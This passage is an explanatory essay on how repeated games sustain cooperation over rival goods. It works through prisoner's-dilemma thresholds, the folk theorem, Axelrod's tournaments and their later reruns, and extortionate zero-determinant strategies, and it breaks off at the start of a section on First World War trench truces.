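# Reciprocity across linked conflicts: how repeated games explain cooperation and defection over rival goods

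## Rival goods, conflicting claims and conditional trade

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its older questions is how parties who want incompatible things can cooperate when no court or government will enforce an agreement. The usual answer is reciprocity in a repeated game, which the same players play over and over. Each side gives way today because the other can return the favour tomorrow, or refuse to. This answer looks weakest when two parties have a single dispute over something only one of them can have, such as a plot of land or a radio licence. Whatever one side gives up, the other takes, so there seems to be nothing to trade. If the same parties have several such disputes, or one that recurs, each can make a concession in one dispute or round depend on a concession in another.

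Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it keeps everybody else from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated rivalry as purely technological and distinguished it from excludability, an owner's power to keep others out, which also depends on the law. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rival because it cannot hold two cars, but in practice nobody is excluded from it because guarding it would cost too much relative to its value. A design for a new product is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once.

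A dispute is one contest between two parties over one rival good or one issue. Rivalry is a property of the good, while whether the contest is zero-sum depends on the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. SIUE's teaching notes, *A very fast intro to classic game theory*, use matching pennies as the example. A game whose payoffs always add up to 10 is played the same way as one whose payoffs add up to zero, because adding a constant to everyone's score doesn't change anyone's choices.

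Treating the two ideas as one does little harm in a single dispute. Suppose X and Y both want one item, and if both claim it, each gets it with probability one half. Their chances add up to one whatever they do, so anything that raises X's chance lowers Y's. X may want the item four times as much as Y does, but neither can benefit from that difference if X has nothing else to offer.

### Two items, two claimants

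Suppose X and Y now have a second dispute. Item 1 is worth 4 to X and 1 to Y, and item 2 is worth 1 to X and 4 to Y. If only one party claims an item, that party gets it. If both claim it, each gets it with probability one half. In this example, a party cooperates by conceding the item it values less and defects by claiming both.

If both cooperate, X takes item 1, Y takes item 2, and each has 4. If both defect, each has an even chance at everything, worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 on average. If X defects while Y cooperates, X gets item 1 unopposed and an even chance at item 2, which comes to 4.5, while Y has only its even chance at item 2, worth 2. With X's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

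| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 4.5 |
| X defects | 4.5, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation), R for mutual cooperation (the reward), P for mutual defection (the punishment) and S for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the payoffs here fit that order (4.5 > 4 > 2.5 > 2). X and Y each gain 0.5 by claiming both items, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, both claim everything, and each gets 2.5 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual cooperation.

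In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker then supplied the story of two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a more everyday version that is closer to X and Y. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both do better if they swap than if both keep their caps.

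In both the cap game and the two-item game, R + P equals T + S. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, call such games additive: each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own move and a part that depends on their opponent's. When X concedes item 2, X loses 0.5, the value of an even chance at something worth 1. Y gains 2, because an even chance at something worth 4 becomes a certainty. The difference of 1.5 is the gain from trade, which arises even though both items remain just as rival and nobody has produced anything new.

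X and Y could solve the problem by signing a contract if a court would enforce it. Without a court, even letting one side move first does not help. David Hume illustrated this with two farmers, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once the first harvest is in, so he does not help with it, and both lose their crops. Aumann (2005), in his Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, compared repetition to a court. Repetition works as an enforcement mechanism because a party that takes help and gives none back has to face the same neighbour next season.

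Linkage means making one's conduct in one dispute depend on what the other party did in a different one. It can be friendly or coercive. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, set out to explain the kind that benefits both sides, though they remarked that most of the well-publicised proposals of their day looked like attempts by countries to extend a dominant position on one issue to others. X and Y can link issues to their mutual advantage because Y most wants the item that X cares least about.

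### How much the future has to count

Suppose X and Y face a new pair of items with the same values in every round, and neither knows of any last round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next round relative to this one. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end before the next round. If a party would value a guaranteed payoff next round at 0.9 of its face value, but thinks the game has only an even chance of continuing, its δ is 0.45. In laboratory experiments, δ is usually the chance of another round, which the experimenters set and announce.

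The simplest way to make cooperation conditional is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other party defects and then defects in every later round. John Nash described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He observed that it is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

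Suppose Y plays the grim trigger. If X cooperates throughout, it collects R in every round, and the discounted sum R + δR + δ²R + … comes to R/(1 − δ). If X defects now, it collects T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is worth X's while if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

X gains nothing by waiting a few rounds before it defects, because it faces the same comparison in every round. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) derive the same condition in *Multigame contact and cooperation* and note that no other strategy sustains cooperation in every round at a lower δ, since the grim trigger already punishes as harshly as the game allows.

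For the two items the threshold is 0.5/2, or 0.25. By defecting, X gains 0.5 once and loses 1.5 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, lasting cooperation is worth 8 to X and defection 7, so X cooperates. At δ = 0.1 the figures are about 4.4 and about 4.8, so defecting is rational, even if both parties can see that they would do better by cooperating. Where several disputes are each a prisoner's dilemma, a party can also punish a defection in one by defecting in all of them, so a single pooled threshold applies to the whole set.

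A threshold of 0.25 is low compared with the one in an example of Aumann's. Every year, Rowena decides whether she and Colin receive 10 each or she takes 100 and leaves him 1, and Colin can cancel the division so that both get nothing. If he threatens to cancel every division after the first time she takes 100, the same formula gives a threshold of (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9. If Rowena values next year's dollar at less than 90 cents, no threat from Colin will stop her from taking the 100. Aumann concluded that players who are too eager for results now may never get peace, because only later consequences restrain them. He admitted that this lesson about war was paradoxical.

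### When there is nothing to gain

Now suppose both parties value each item at 2.5. If they take one item each, R = 2.5. If both claim everything, each again averages 2.5, so P = 2.5 as well. T is 3.75 and S is 1.25, so the payoffs add up to 5 in every cell. The threshold is 1.25/1.25 = 1, which no party that discounts the future at all can meet. Even a party that did not discount would gain nothing by cooperating.

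No scheme more elaborate than the grim trigger would do better, because each side can guarantee itself an average of 2.5. If X claims both items in every round, it gets at least an even chance at each, whatever Y does, and the same is true for Y. Since only 5 is available in each round, X could average more than 2.5 only if Y averaged less, which Y can always prevent. Neither side can therefore offer a reward above 2.5 or threaten a punishment below it. Sorin's (1992) survey, *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, calls repeated zero-sum games "trivial" because each player can keep playing the one-shot optimal strategy, and the value of the game does not change. Linking ten such disputes instead of two would not help, since the combined total would still be fixed.

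The arithmetic assumes that nobody minds risk. If a party preferred one item for certain to a gamble on getting none, one or both, there would be some joint gain even in this version.

Fighting usually causes losses, too. Suppose the valuations stay equal, but each side loses 0.5 for every item that both claim. Mutual cooperation still gives 2.5, since nothing is contested, but mutual defection now gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. T falls to 3.25 and S to 0.75. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, with a threshold of 0.75/1.75, or 3/7, about 0.43. Because X and Y have the same tastes, their gains from cooperation come only from avoiding the losses of fighting. Each can now guarantee itself only 1.5, which leaves 2 of the total 5 to be gained by agreement.

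The threshold reflects both sources of joint gain. If each party values its preferred item at h and the other item at l, and contesting an item reduces each side's payoff by k, the threshold is (l − 2k)/(h + 2k).

| Values (h, l) | Cost per contested item (k) | T | R | P | S | Guaranteed payoff | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
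| 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3/7 |
| 4, 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, where tastes differ and fighting is costly, there is no temptation, because an even chance at an item worth 1 is worth 0.5, the same as the cost of contesting it. This assumes that the parties care about their own gains. A party that cared only about its lead over the other would face a fixed total in every row.

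### The folk theorem

A long future can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. According to the folk theorem, any outcome that gives every player more than that player can guarantee alone can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that for two players the result still holds when players discount future payoffs and make only threats they would actually carry out. Manea (2016) points out in his lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, that the proof is easy for a prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium and holds both players to their guaranteed payoffs, so the threat of it can sustain any better outcome. In a fixed-total game, no outcome gives both players more than they can guarantee alone, so the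 theorem does not apply.

In the original two-item example, each player is guaranteed 2.5. Suppose X claims both items in every other round while Y always concedes item 1. X then averages 4.25 and Y averages 3. If refusing would trigger permanent mutual defection, a patient Y does better to accept this unequal arrangement. The same holds as long as X claims both items in fewer than three-quarters of the rounds, the point at which Y's average falls to 2.5. Sorin gives stranger examples, in which two players are friendly only on odd days or only in prime-numbered rounds. Each keeps to the schedule because the other will turn permanently aggressive if it deviates.

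Defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however impatient the parties are. If Y will always claim both items, X loses 0.5 a round by conceding. Aumann condensed the theorem into "Repetition Enables Cooperation", and "enables" matters because repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Sorin thought the set of equilibria seemed too large. The theory allows full cooperation, permanent conflict and nearly every bargain in between, so it cannot predict which of them two particular rivals will reach. It does rule out any arrangement that leaves a party with less than it could get by fighting for everything.

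### A known last round

Suppose instead that X and Y know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten, each claims both items because there is no later round in which to be punished. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they have no reason to concede in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, extends back to the first round. X and Y therefore claim everything from the start and collect 25 each over the ten rounds, when they could have had 40.

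The unravelling depends on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium that gives both sides no more than their guarantees. Sorin reports a theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna that a long game of known length can sustain nearly every outcome an endless one can, if each player has some one-shot equilibrium that gives that player more than the guarantee. The players can save these equilibria for the closing rounds as a reward for good behaviour and withhold them from a defector.

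People do not behave as the induction requires, at least not early on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, play in long games of fixed length differs little from play in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. One explanation is that the argument assumes too much certainty. X must be sure that Y is rational, sure that Y is sure of X, and so on, and must stay sure even after Y has conceded eight times in a row. David Kreps and three colleagues proved in 1982 that a small suspicion that the other player simply copies one's last move is enough to keep two rational players cooperating until near the end. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of irrationality the players suspect, however small its probability, can produce every outcome of the endless game, including the bad ones.

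A philosopher's version of the argument would make cooperation unravel nearly everywhere. A shopkeeper and a customer both know they will make no more than a trillion sales in their lifetimes, so the induction can start from that limit. The reply is that an upper limit is not enough if people also know, at every stage, their chances of meeting again. The induction then needs a date when further dealings become impossible, or too unlikely to be worth protecting, and each person must know that the other has worked out the same date. Shopkeepers and customers have no such date in mind, though parties to a contract with an expiry clause may well have one.

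### Defection as temptation and as punishment

When two items are in dispute, a party defects by claiming both. X may defect out of temptation, to gain an extra 0.5 while Y concedes, or as punishment, because Y claimed both items in the previous round. An observer who sees only one round cannot tell which it is without knowing the history. If both parties play the grim trigger and δ is above the threshold, neither defects out of temptation, because the other would punish it. If Y never defects, even when provoked, it does not help sustain cooperation, since X's best response is to claim both items in every round, which gives X 4.5 a round and Y 2.

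Whether a threat to punish is believable depends on what the punisher must give up at the time. In a prisoner's dilemma the threat is believable enough, because once X expects Y to claim both items, X does best by claiming both too. Colin, however, can still have 1 when Rowena takes her 100, and he must give it up every year that he punishes her. In Aumann's solution, Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has stopped being profitable. If he fails to punish her, she punishes him; if she fails to do that, he punishes her, and so on. Aumann compared this to a driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, and a policeman who would not take one for fear that the driver will report him.

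Punishment also hurts the punisher, who gets 1.5 less per round in the two-item game than by returning to cooperation, so its length matters. It need not be permanent. If X and Y answer a defection with a single round of mutual defection and then resume cooperating, X gains 0.5 by defecting and loses 1.5 one round later, and the threshold is 1/3 instead of the 1/4 under permanent punishment. With two rounds of punishment it is about 0.26. Patient parties lose nothing by this leniency, and it helps a good deal if either might defect by mistake. If X makes a claim by accident, each side loses 1.5 in every later round under the grim trigger, but only once under a one-round punishment.

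## Axelrod's tournaments and what later strategies showed

The grim trigger is a good choice for X if Y is playing it too. But if Y is a stranger, X doesn't know what Y will play, and the folk theorem hardly narrows the possibilities. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, approached the problem experimentally by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and having the programs play one another.

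### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a primer on playing the game well. Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Axelrod added RANDOM, a program that cooperated or defected with equal probability. Every program played 200 moves against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The payoffs on each move were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by average score over all their games.

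Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit for tat, the simplest entry, which averaged 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

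Nice programs got about 600 points from one another, so their final ranking depended on their scores against the other programs. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attributed much of that ranking to two programs, above all one called Downing. Downing estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose the move it expected to score more in the long run. It started by assuming that opponents did not respond, which led it to defect on its first two moves. Tit for tat retaliated, then cooperated as soon as Downing did, and finished that game with 597 points. The grim trigger, entered by a contestant named Friedman, retaliated for the rest of its game with Downing and got 207 points. It came seventh in the tournament.

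Tit for two tats is more forgiving than tit for tat because it defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. It would have won the tournament, but nobody submitted it, although Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program.

Axelrod (1980) reported the second tournament later that year in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He gave entrants a full analysis of the first tournament and received 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. Each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any move, which removed the known last round and put the weight on future moves far above the threshold of 0.5 that these payoffs imply. Anybody could have entered tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

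Tit for two tats came 24th in the second tournament. Some contestants had concluded from the first tournament that forgiving programs did well, and others that they could gain by exploiting such programs. One of the exploiters, Tester, defected on its first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon began defecting on every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats kept cooperating and averaged 1.5 points a move during this phase, while Tester averaged 4. But Tester came only 46th, because its losses against programs that punished it were greater than its gains from the rest.

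Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It avoids unnecessary conflict by never defecting first, and it makes defection unprofitable by retaliating at once. It stops retaliating once the other player cooperates, so cooperation can resume. It is also easy to recognise, so an opponent can work out that cooperating is the best response.

Axelrod then tested how much the result depended on the set of opponents. Tit for tat won five of six hypothetical tournaments in which he changed the mix of opponents, and came second in the other. In another simulation, programs with higher scores became more common each generation. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations. Then the weak programs it exploited began to disappear, and by the thousandth generation Harrington was gone too. Tit for tat was by then the most common program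 and was still growing fastest. However, all of these tests reused programs written by people who already knew about tit for tat, many of whom had designed their programs to get along with it.

### Winning without outscoring anyone

Tit for tat cannot outscore the opponent it is playing. It defects only when the other player defected on the previous move, so the other player has always defected either as often as tit for tat or once more. The scores are therefore level, or the other player is ahead by T − S, which was 5 points in the tournaments. In the first tournament, tit for tat tied with seven opponents and lost to the other seven.

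Tit for tat won overall because it scored nearly as well as each opponent in games where both scored well. Joss, a variation on tit for tat that defected a tenth of the time after the other player cooperated, outscored twelve of its fourteen opponents in individual games. But it came twelfth overall, with an average score of 304, because most of those games turned into long exchanges of retaliation.

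Tit for tat would have come last if only beating the opponent had counted. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the original entries by the number of opponents they outscored and found no positive correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.) The correlation was −0.45 in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs. When only wins count, each match is zero-sum, whatever the payoffs on each move, and a program that always defects can never lose.

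Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and having the group winners play a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence against tit for tat than it looks, because the finalists were usually nice programs that got almost identical scores against one another. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 points against tit for tat's 595, as happens when it defects on the last two moves. Those defections gained it nothing but lowered tit for tat's score by 5 points, enough to decide a close final. That advantage would disappear if the programs didn't know which move was last.

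Their objection to the payoffs is harder to dismiss. With payoffs of 200, 1, −1 and −200, a single unanswered defection would wipe out the victim's gains from two hundred rounds of cooperation. They conjectured that tit for tat might not win with these payoffs, and cited simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

Tournament results also depend on the rules about who may enter. The 2004 tournament was supposed to test reciprocity between two players. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, recount how a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and work together to raise the score of one of them. By colluding, three of the programs took the top places.

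### One mistaken move

Axelrod's programs always made the move they intended. If two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and X defects by mistake, Y retaliates on the next move while X, copying Y's last move, cooperates. Then X retaliates while Y cooperates, and so on. A pair playing win-stay lose-shift recovers within two rounds:

| Round | Both play tit for tat (X, Y) | Both play win-stay lose-shift (X, Y) |
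|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (X's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

While the alternation lasts, each tit-for-tat player averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. A second mistake ends the alternation and is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, either of which lasts until the next mistake. If mistakes are rare, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player then averages 2.25 points a move, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

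Similarly, when tit for tat played Joss, Joss's first unprovoked defection, on move 6, started a run of alternating defections. Another on move 25 led to mutual defection for the remaining 176 moves. Joss won 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each player 600.

Generous tit for tat solves the problem by sometimes ignoring a defection. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If both players use it, the alternating defections end the first time one of them doesn't retaliate. With q = 1/3, there are two retaliations on average before that happens.

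Too much generosity would make defection profitable. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, with b greater than c. Against generous tit for tat, a player who always cooperates averages b − c. A player who always defects pays nothing and receives b whenever the other player is generous, for an average of bq. Cooperation is the better choice if

b − c ≥ bq, or q ≤ 1 − c/b.

In an additive game, as Lesigang and colleagues explain, a strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move always has a best response that makes the same move every time, so no more complicated plan can beat both always conceding and always defecting. For the two items, conceding lowers a player's payoff by c = 0.5 and raises the other side's by b = 2, so X can overlook up to three-quarters of Y's defections. If the players discount the future by a factor δ per round, the limit falls to 1 − c/(δb),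 because retaliation comes one round after the defection. At δ = 0.5, X can overlook no more than half.

The tournament game is not additive, and the limit on q is lower. Always defecting against generous tit for tat earns an average of 1 + 4q per round, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is at most 1/2. But a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 in one round and an average of 3q in the next. This does no better than two rounds of mutual cooperation only if 5 + 3q is at most 6, so q can be at most 1/3.

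Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if the payoff was T or R and changes it if the payoff was P or S. After a mistaken defection, the player who made it has received T and defects again, while the other has received S and switches to defection. Both then get P, so both switch back to cooperation. Like one round of mutual punishment, the strategy deters defection if T − R is no more than δ(R − P). For the two items, the threshold is again 1/3. With the tournament payoffs, the condition is 2 ≤ 2δ, which fails for any player who discounts the future. A player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift gets 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, the same as by cooperating.

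Win-stay lose-shift has one advantage over both versions of tit for tat. If it defects by mistake against an opponent who always cooperates, it gets T and keeps defecting. This matters when strategies spread by imitation. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance and leave the population open to defectors. Wang and Li (2024), in *Dominant strategy in repeated games on networks*, showed that a strategy must exploit unconditional cooperators to prevent this drift. It must also sustain cooperation once both players cooperate and limit its tolerance after a defection. Under their assumptions, in which payoffs influence imitation only weakly, strategies that remember one round and meet these conditions can withstand competition on any network. With the tournament payoffs, such a strategy must return to cooperation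 after mutual defection less than two-thirds of the time. Win-stay lose-shift always returns, so it is too tolerant there, though not in the two-item game.

### Extortion

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant. A player's surplus is the amount by which their average payoff exceeds P, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortionate zero-determinant strategy guarantees that its user's surplus is a fixed multiple of the other player's.

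In one example with the tournament payoffs, X gets three times Y's surplus with a strategy that depends only on the previous round. X cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated in that round, 1/2 if only X cooperated, 7/26 if only Y cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

The proof needs only the long-run frequencies of these outcomes, which can be written CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move first. Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation on the next move must equal its rate on this one. After CC, X's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. After CD it falls from 1 to 1/2, a change of −13/26, and after DC it rises from 0 to 7/26. After DD it stays at 0. These changes have to cancel out, so

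−4·CC − 13·CD + 7·DC = 0.

X's surplus is 2 in a CC round, −1 in CD, 4 in DC and 0 in DD, and Y's surplus in the same rounds is 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times Y's surplus from X's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0, the same numbers as in the equation. X's average surplus is therefore three times Y's.

If Y always cooperates, CC makes up 7/11 of the rounds and DC the other 4/11. X averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11. If Y always defects, both players end up with 1. Y can raise its own payoff only by raising X's by three times as much, so a player who cares only about its own points does best by always cooperating.

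Extortion works less well against opponents that don't adapt in this way. Tit for tat equalises the two players' long-run payoffs, so an extortionist's surplus can be three times its opponent's only if both are zero. Two extortionists also bring each other down to 1, because each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's. A lone unconditional cooperator in a large population of extortionists averages 1.91, while most of the extortionists' games bring them only 1. In a group of three, though, each extortionist averages about 2.36, because half its games are against the cooperator. In a group of five, the extortionists' average drops to 1.68, below the cooperator's 1.91.

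Simulations of evolving populations are consistent with this arithmetic. Christian Adami and Arend Hintze concluded in 2013 that extortionate strategies are unstable because they do badly against each other. In the same year, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortionists in a large population can help cooperation get started. They can compete with unconditional defectors, then decline as more cooperative strategies spread.

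People don't always choose the best response either. In 2014, Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched volunteers with computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones. At a ratio of three to one, a player who refuses loses one point for every three the extortionist loses, and a person who cares about fairness may accept that loss.

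Players can do better by caring about fairness. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies in a game with b = 2 and c = 1. When both players adopted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. When one player tried to raise the joint payoff and keep the two payoffs close, nearly all pairs did, even with the other player still selfish. The fairer player made cooperation worthwhile for the selfish one by cooperating conditionally. McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment and found that selfish learning could not explain what people did when higher payoffs conflicted with fairness. More generally, Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, judged that theory is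 better at predicting when people will cooperate than which strategies they will use in games with no fixed end.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak proposed in 2018 that most successful strategies belong to one of two groups. A partner is never the first to defect and ensures that the other player cannot average more than R, or even as much as R unless both do. A rival ensures that it never averages less than the other player. A partner therefore gives up the chance of coming out ahead, and a rival gives up some mutual gains to avoid falling behind. With the tournament payoffs and no mistakes, the strategies covered so far fit in as follows:

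| Strategy | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | no | no |
| Always defect | no | yes |
| Grim trigger | yes | yes |
| Tit for tat | yes | yes |
| Generous tit for tat, q below 1/3 | yes | no |
| Win-stay lose-shift | no | no |
| The extortionate example | no | yes |

Win-stay lose-shift only just fails to be a partner, because a constant defector averages exactly 3 against it, but it is a partner in the two-item game.

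Tit for tat can be both a partner and a rival only if nobody makes mistakes. According to Wang and Li, a strategy that remembers only one round must never cooperate after mutual defection to avoid falling behind. But two players who follow that rule can't return to cooperation once a mistake has led them into mutual defection. Some strategies with longer memories can both avoid exploitation and recover from mistakes, and Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek call these friendly rivals.

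Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak found that rivals do better in small populations and short relationships, while partners do better in large populations and stable relationships. Two parties with nobody else to deal with are the smallest possible population. If each cares mainly about its lead over the other, both have reason to play as rivals, and they forgo the gains from cooperation.

### Reruns and larger fields

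The final code for Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the entrants' programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. He reported only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves), but the average length he gave, 151 moves, implies that the fifth was 156.

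Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. An entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so with different random numbers it might well have become the famous strategy. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but has ways of breaking out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks the opponent's play, and switches to defection if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. The original runner-up, Champion, fell to twelfth, perhaps because the surviving code differs from the version Axelrod ran.

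The field suited tit for tat because its programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average and many resembled the previous winner. When Knight and colleagues added one newer strategy to the original field, tit for tat still won in about 85 per cent of cases, and when they added four, it won in about 75 per cent. But when each move had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Most contestants might have written different programs if Axelrod had warned them about mistakes, so this result is a better test of the strategies than of the people who wrote them.

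They also combined the original field with strategies from a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had run in 2012 to test Press and Dyson's ideas. A generous zero-determinant strategy won. It cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD. The same calculation as for extortion shows that, whenever the players fall short of R, its shortfall is twice the opponent's. Borufsen's program came second, generous tit for tat with q = 0.33 third, and tit for tat fourth.

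Tit for tat does much worse in larger and more varied fields. In 2017, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* described a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit for tat never won. Knight and colleagues assembled 272 strategies, including the original entries, and most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. The trained strategies cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. But they had an advantage because their designers had trained them against many of the strategies they later met.

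In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments among random groups drawn from 195 strategies, so their results depended less on a single set of entrants. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, and zero-determinant strategies usually did poorly. In an earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight found that tit for tat's median finish in standard tournaments was about a third of the way down the rankings. They also found that strategies that mostly defected ranked highest when the chance of a game ending after each move exceeded about 0.1.

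A 0.1 chance of ending after each round corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.5. Above that threshold, two players who expect each other to cooperate conditionally can keep doing so. Defection can still score better in a mixed field without contradicting the theory, because some opponents never retaliate and others never cooperate.

The 2024 study revised Axelrod's advice to contestants:

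| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious of the other player's score | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Still good advice if mistakes don't occur or games are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games and be generous when mistakes occur |
| Don't be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| (none) | Adjust to how much the rest of the field cooperates |

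The biggest change since Axelrod's tournaments is that complex strategies can do well. Axelrod's entrants had to guess what they would face, and most of those who wrote elaborate programs guessed wrong. A strategy trained on hundreds of opponents can learn which ones to exploit and which to leave alone. Press and Dyson had shown that a longer memory brings no advantage against an opponent with a short one, but Glynatsi and colleagues point out that this result applies to a single pair. In a tournament, memory also helps a player tell different kinds of opponent apart.

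The advice about matching the field's level of cooperation is only a rough guide. In the rerun with 1 per cent mistakes, the winner cooperated on 61 per cent of moves, slightly below the average of 65. In the tournament of 272 strategies without mistakes, the winner cooperated on 76 per cent, well above the average of 63. Two parties in the same disputes year after year face only each other, so neither gains from exploitable strangers like those that helped the trained strategies win.

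## Truces between enemy trenches, 1914 to 1916

On the Western Front of the First World War, two battalions in opposing trenches could also spend weeks facing only each other. Their armies were fighting over ground that only one of them could hold. Yet between major battles, many front-line units let each other eat, fetch supplies and repair trenches in peace. Soldiers called this "live and let live". In *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls learning of the practice from a review of a book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. This practice became the main historical case in his *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

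Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914-18* (1980) drew on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and on some French and German material. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of the book, large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat. During the rest, soldiers often had some choice about how hard to fight.

### How the truces began

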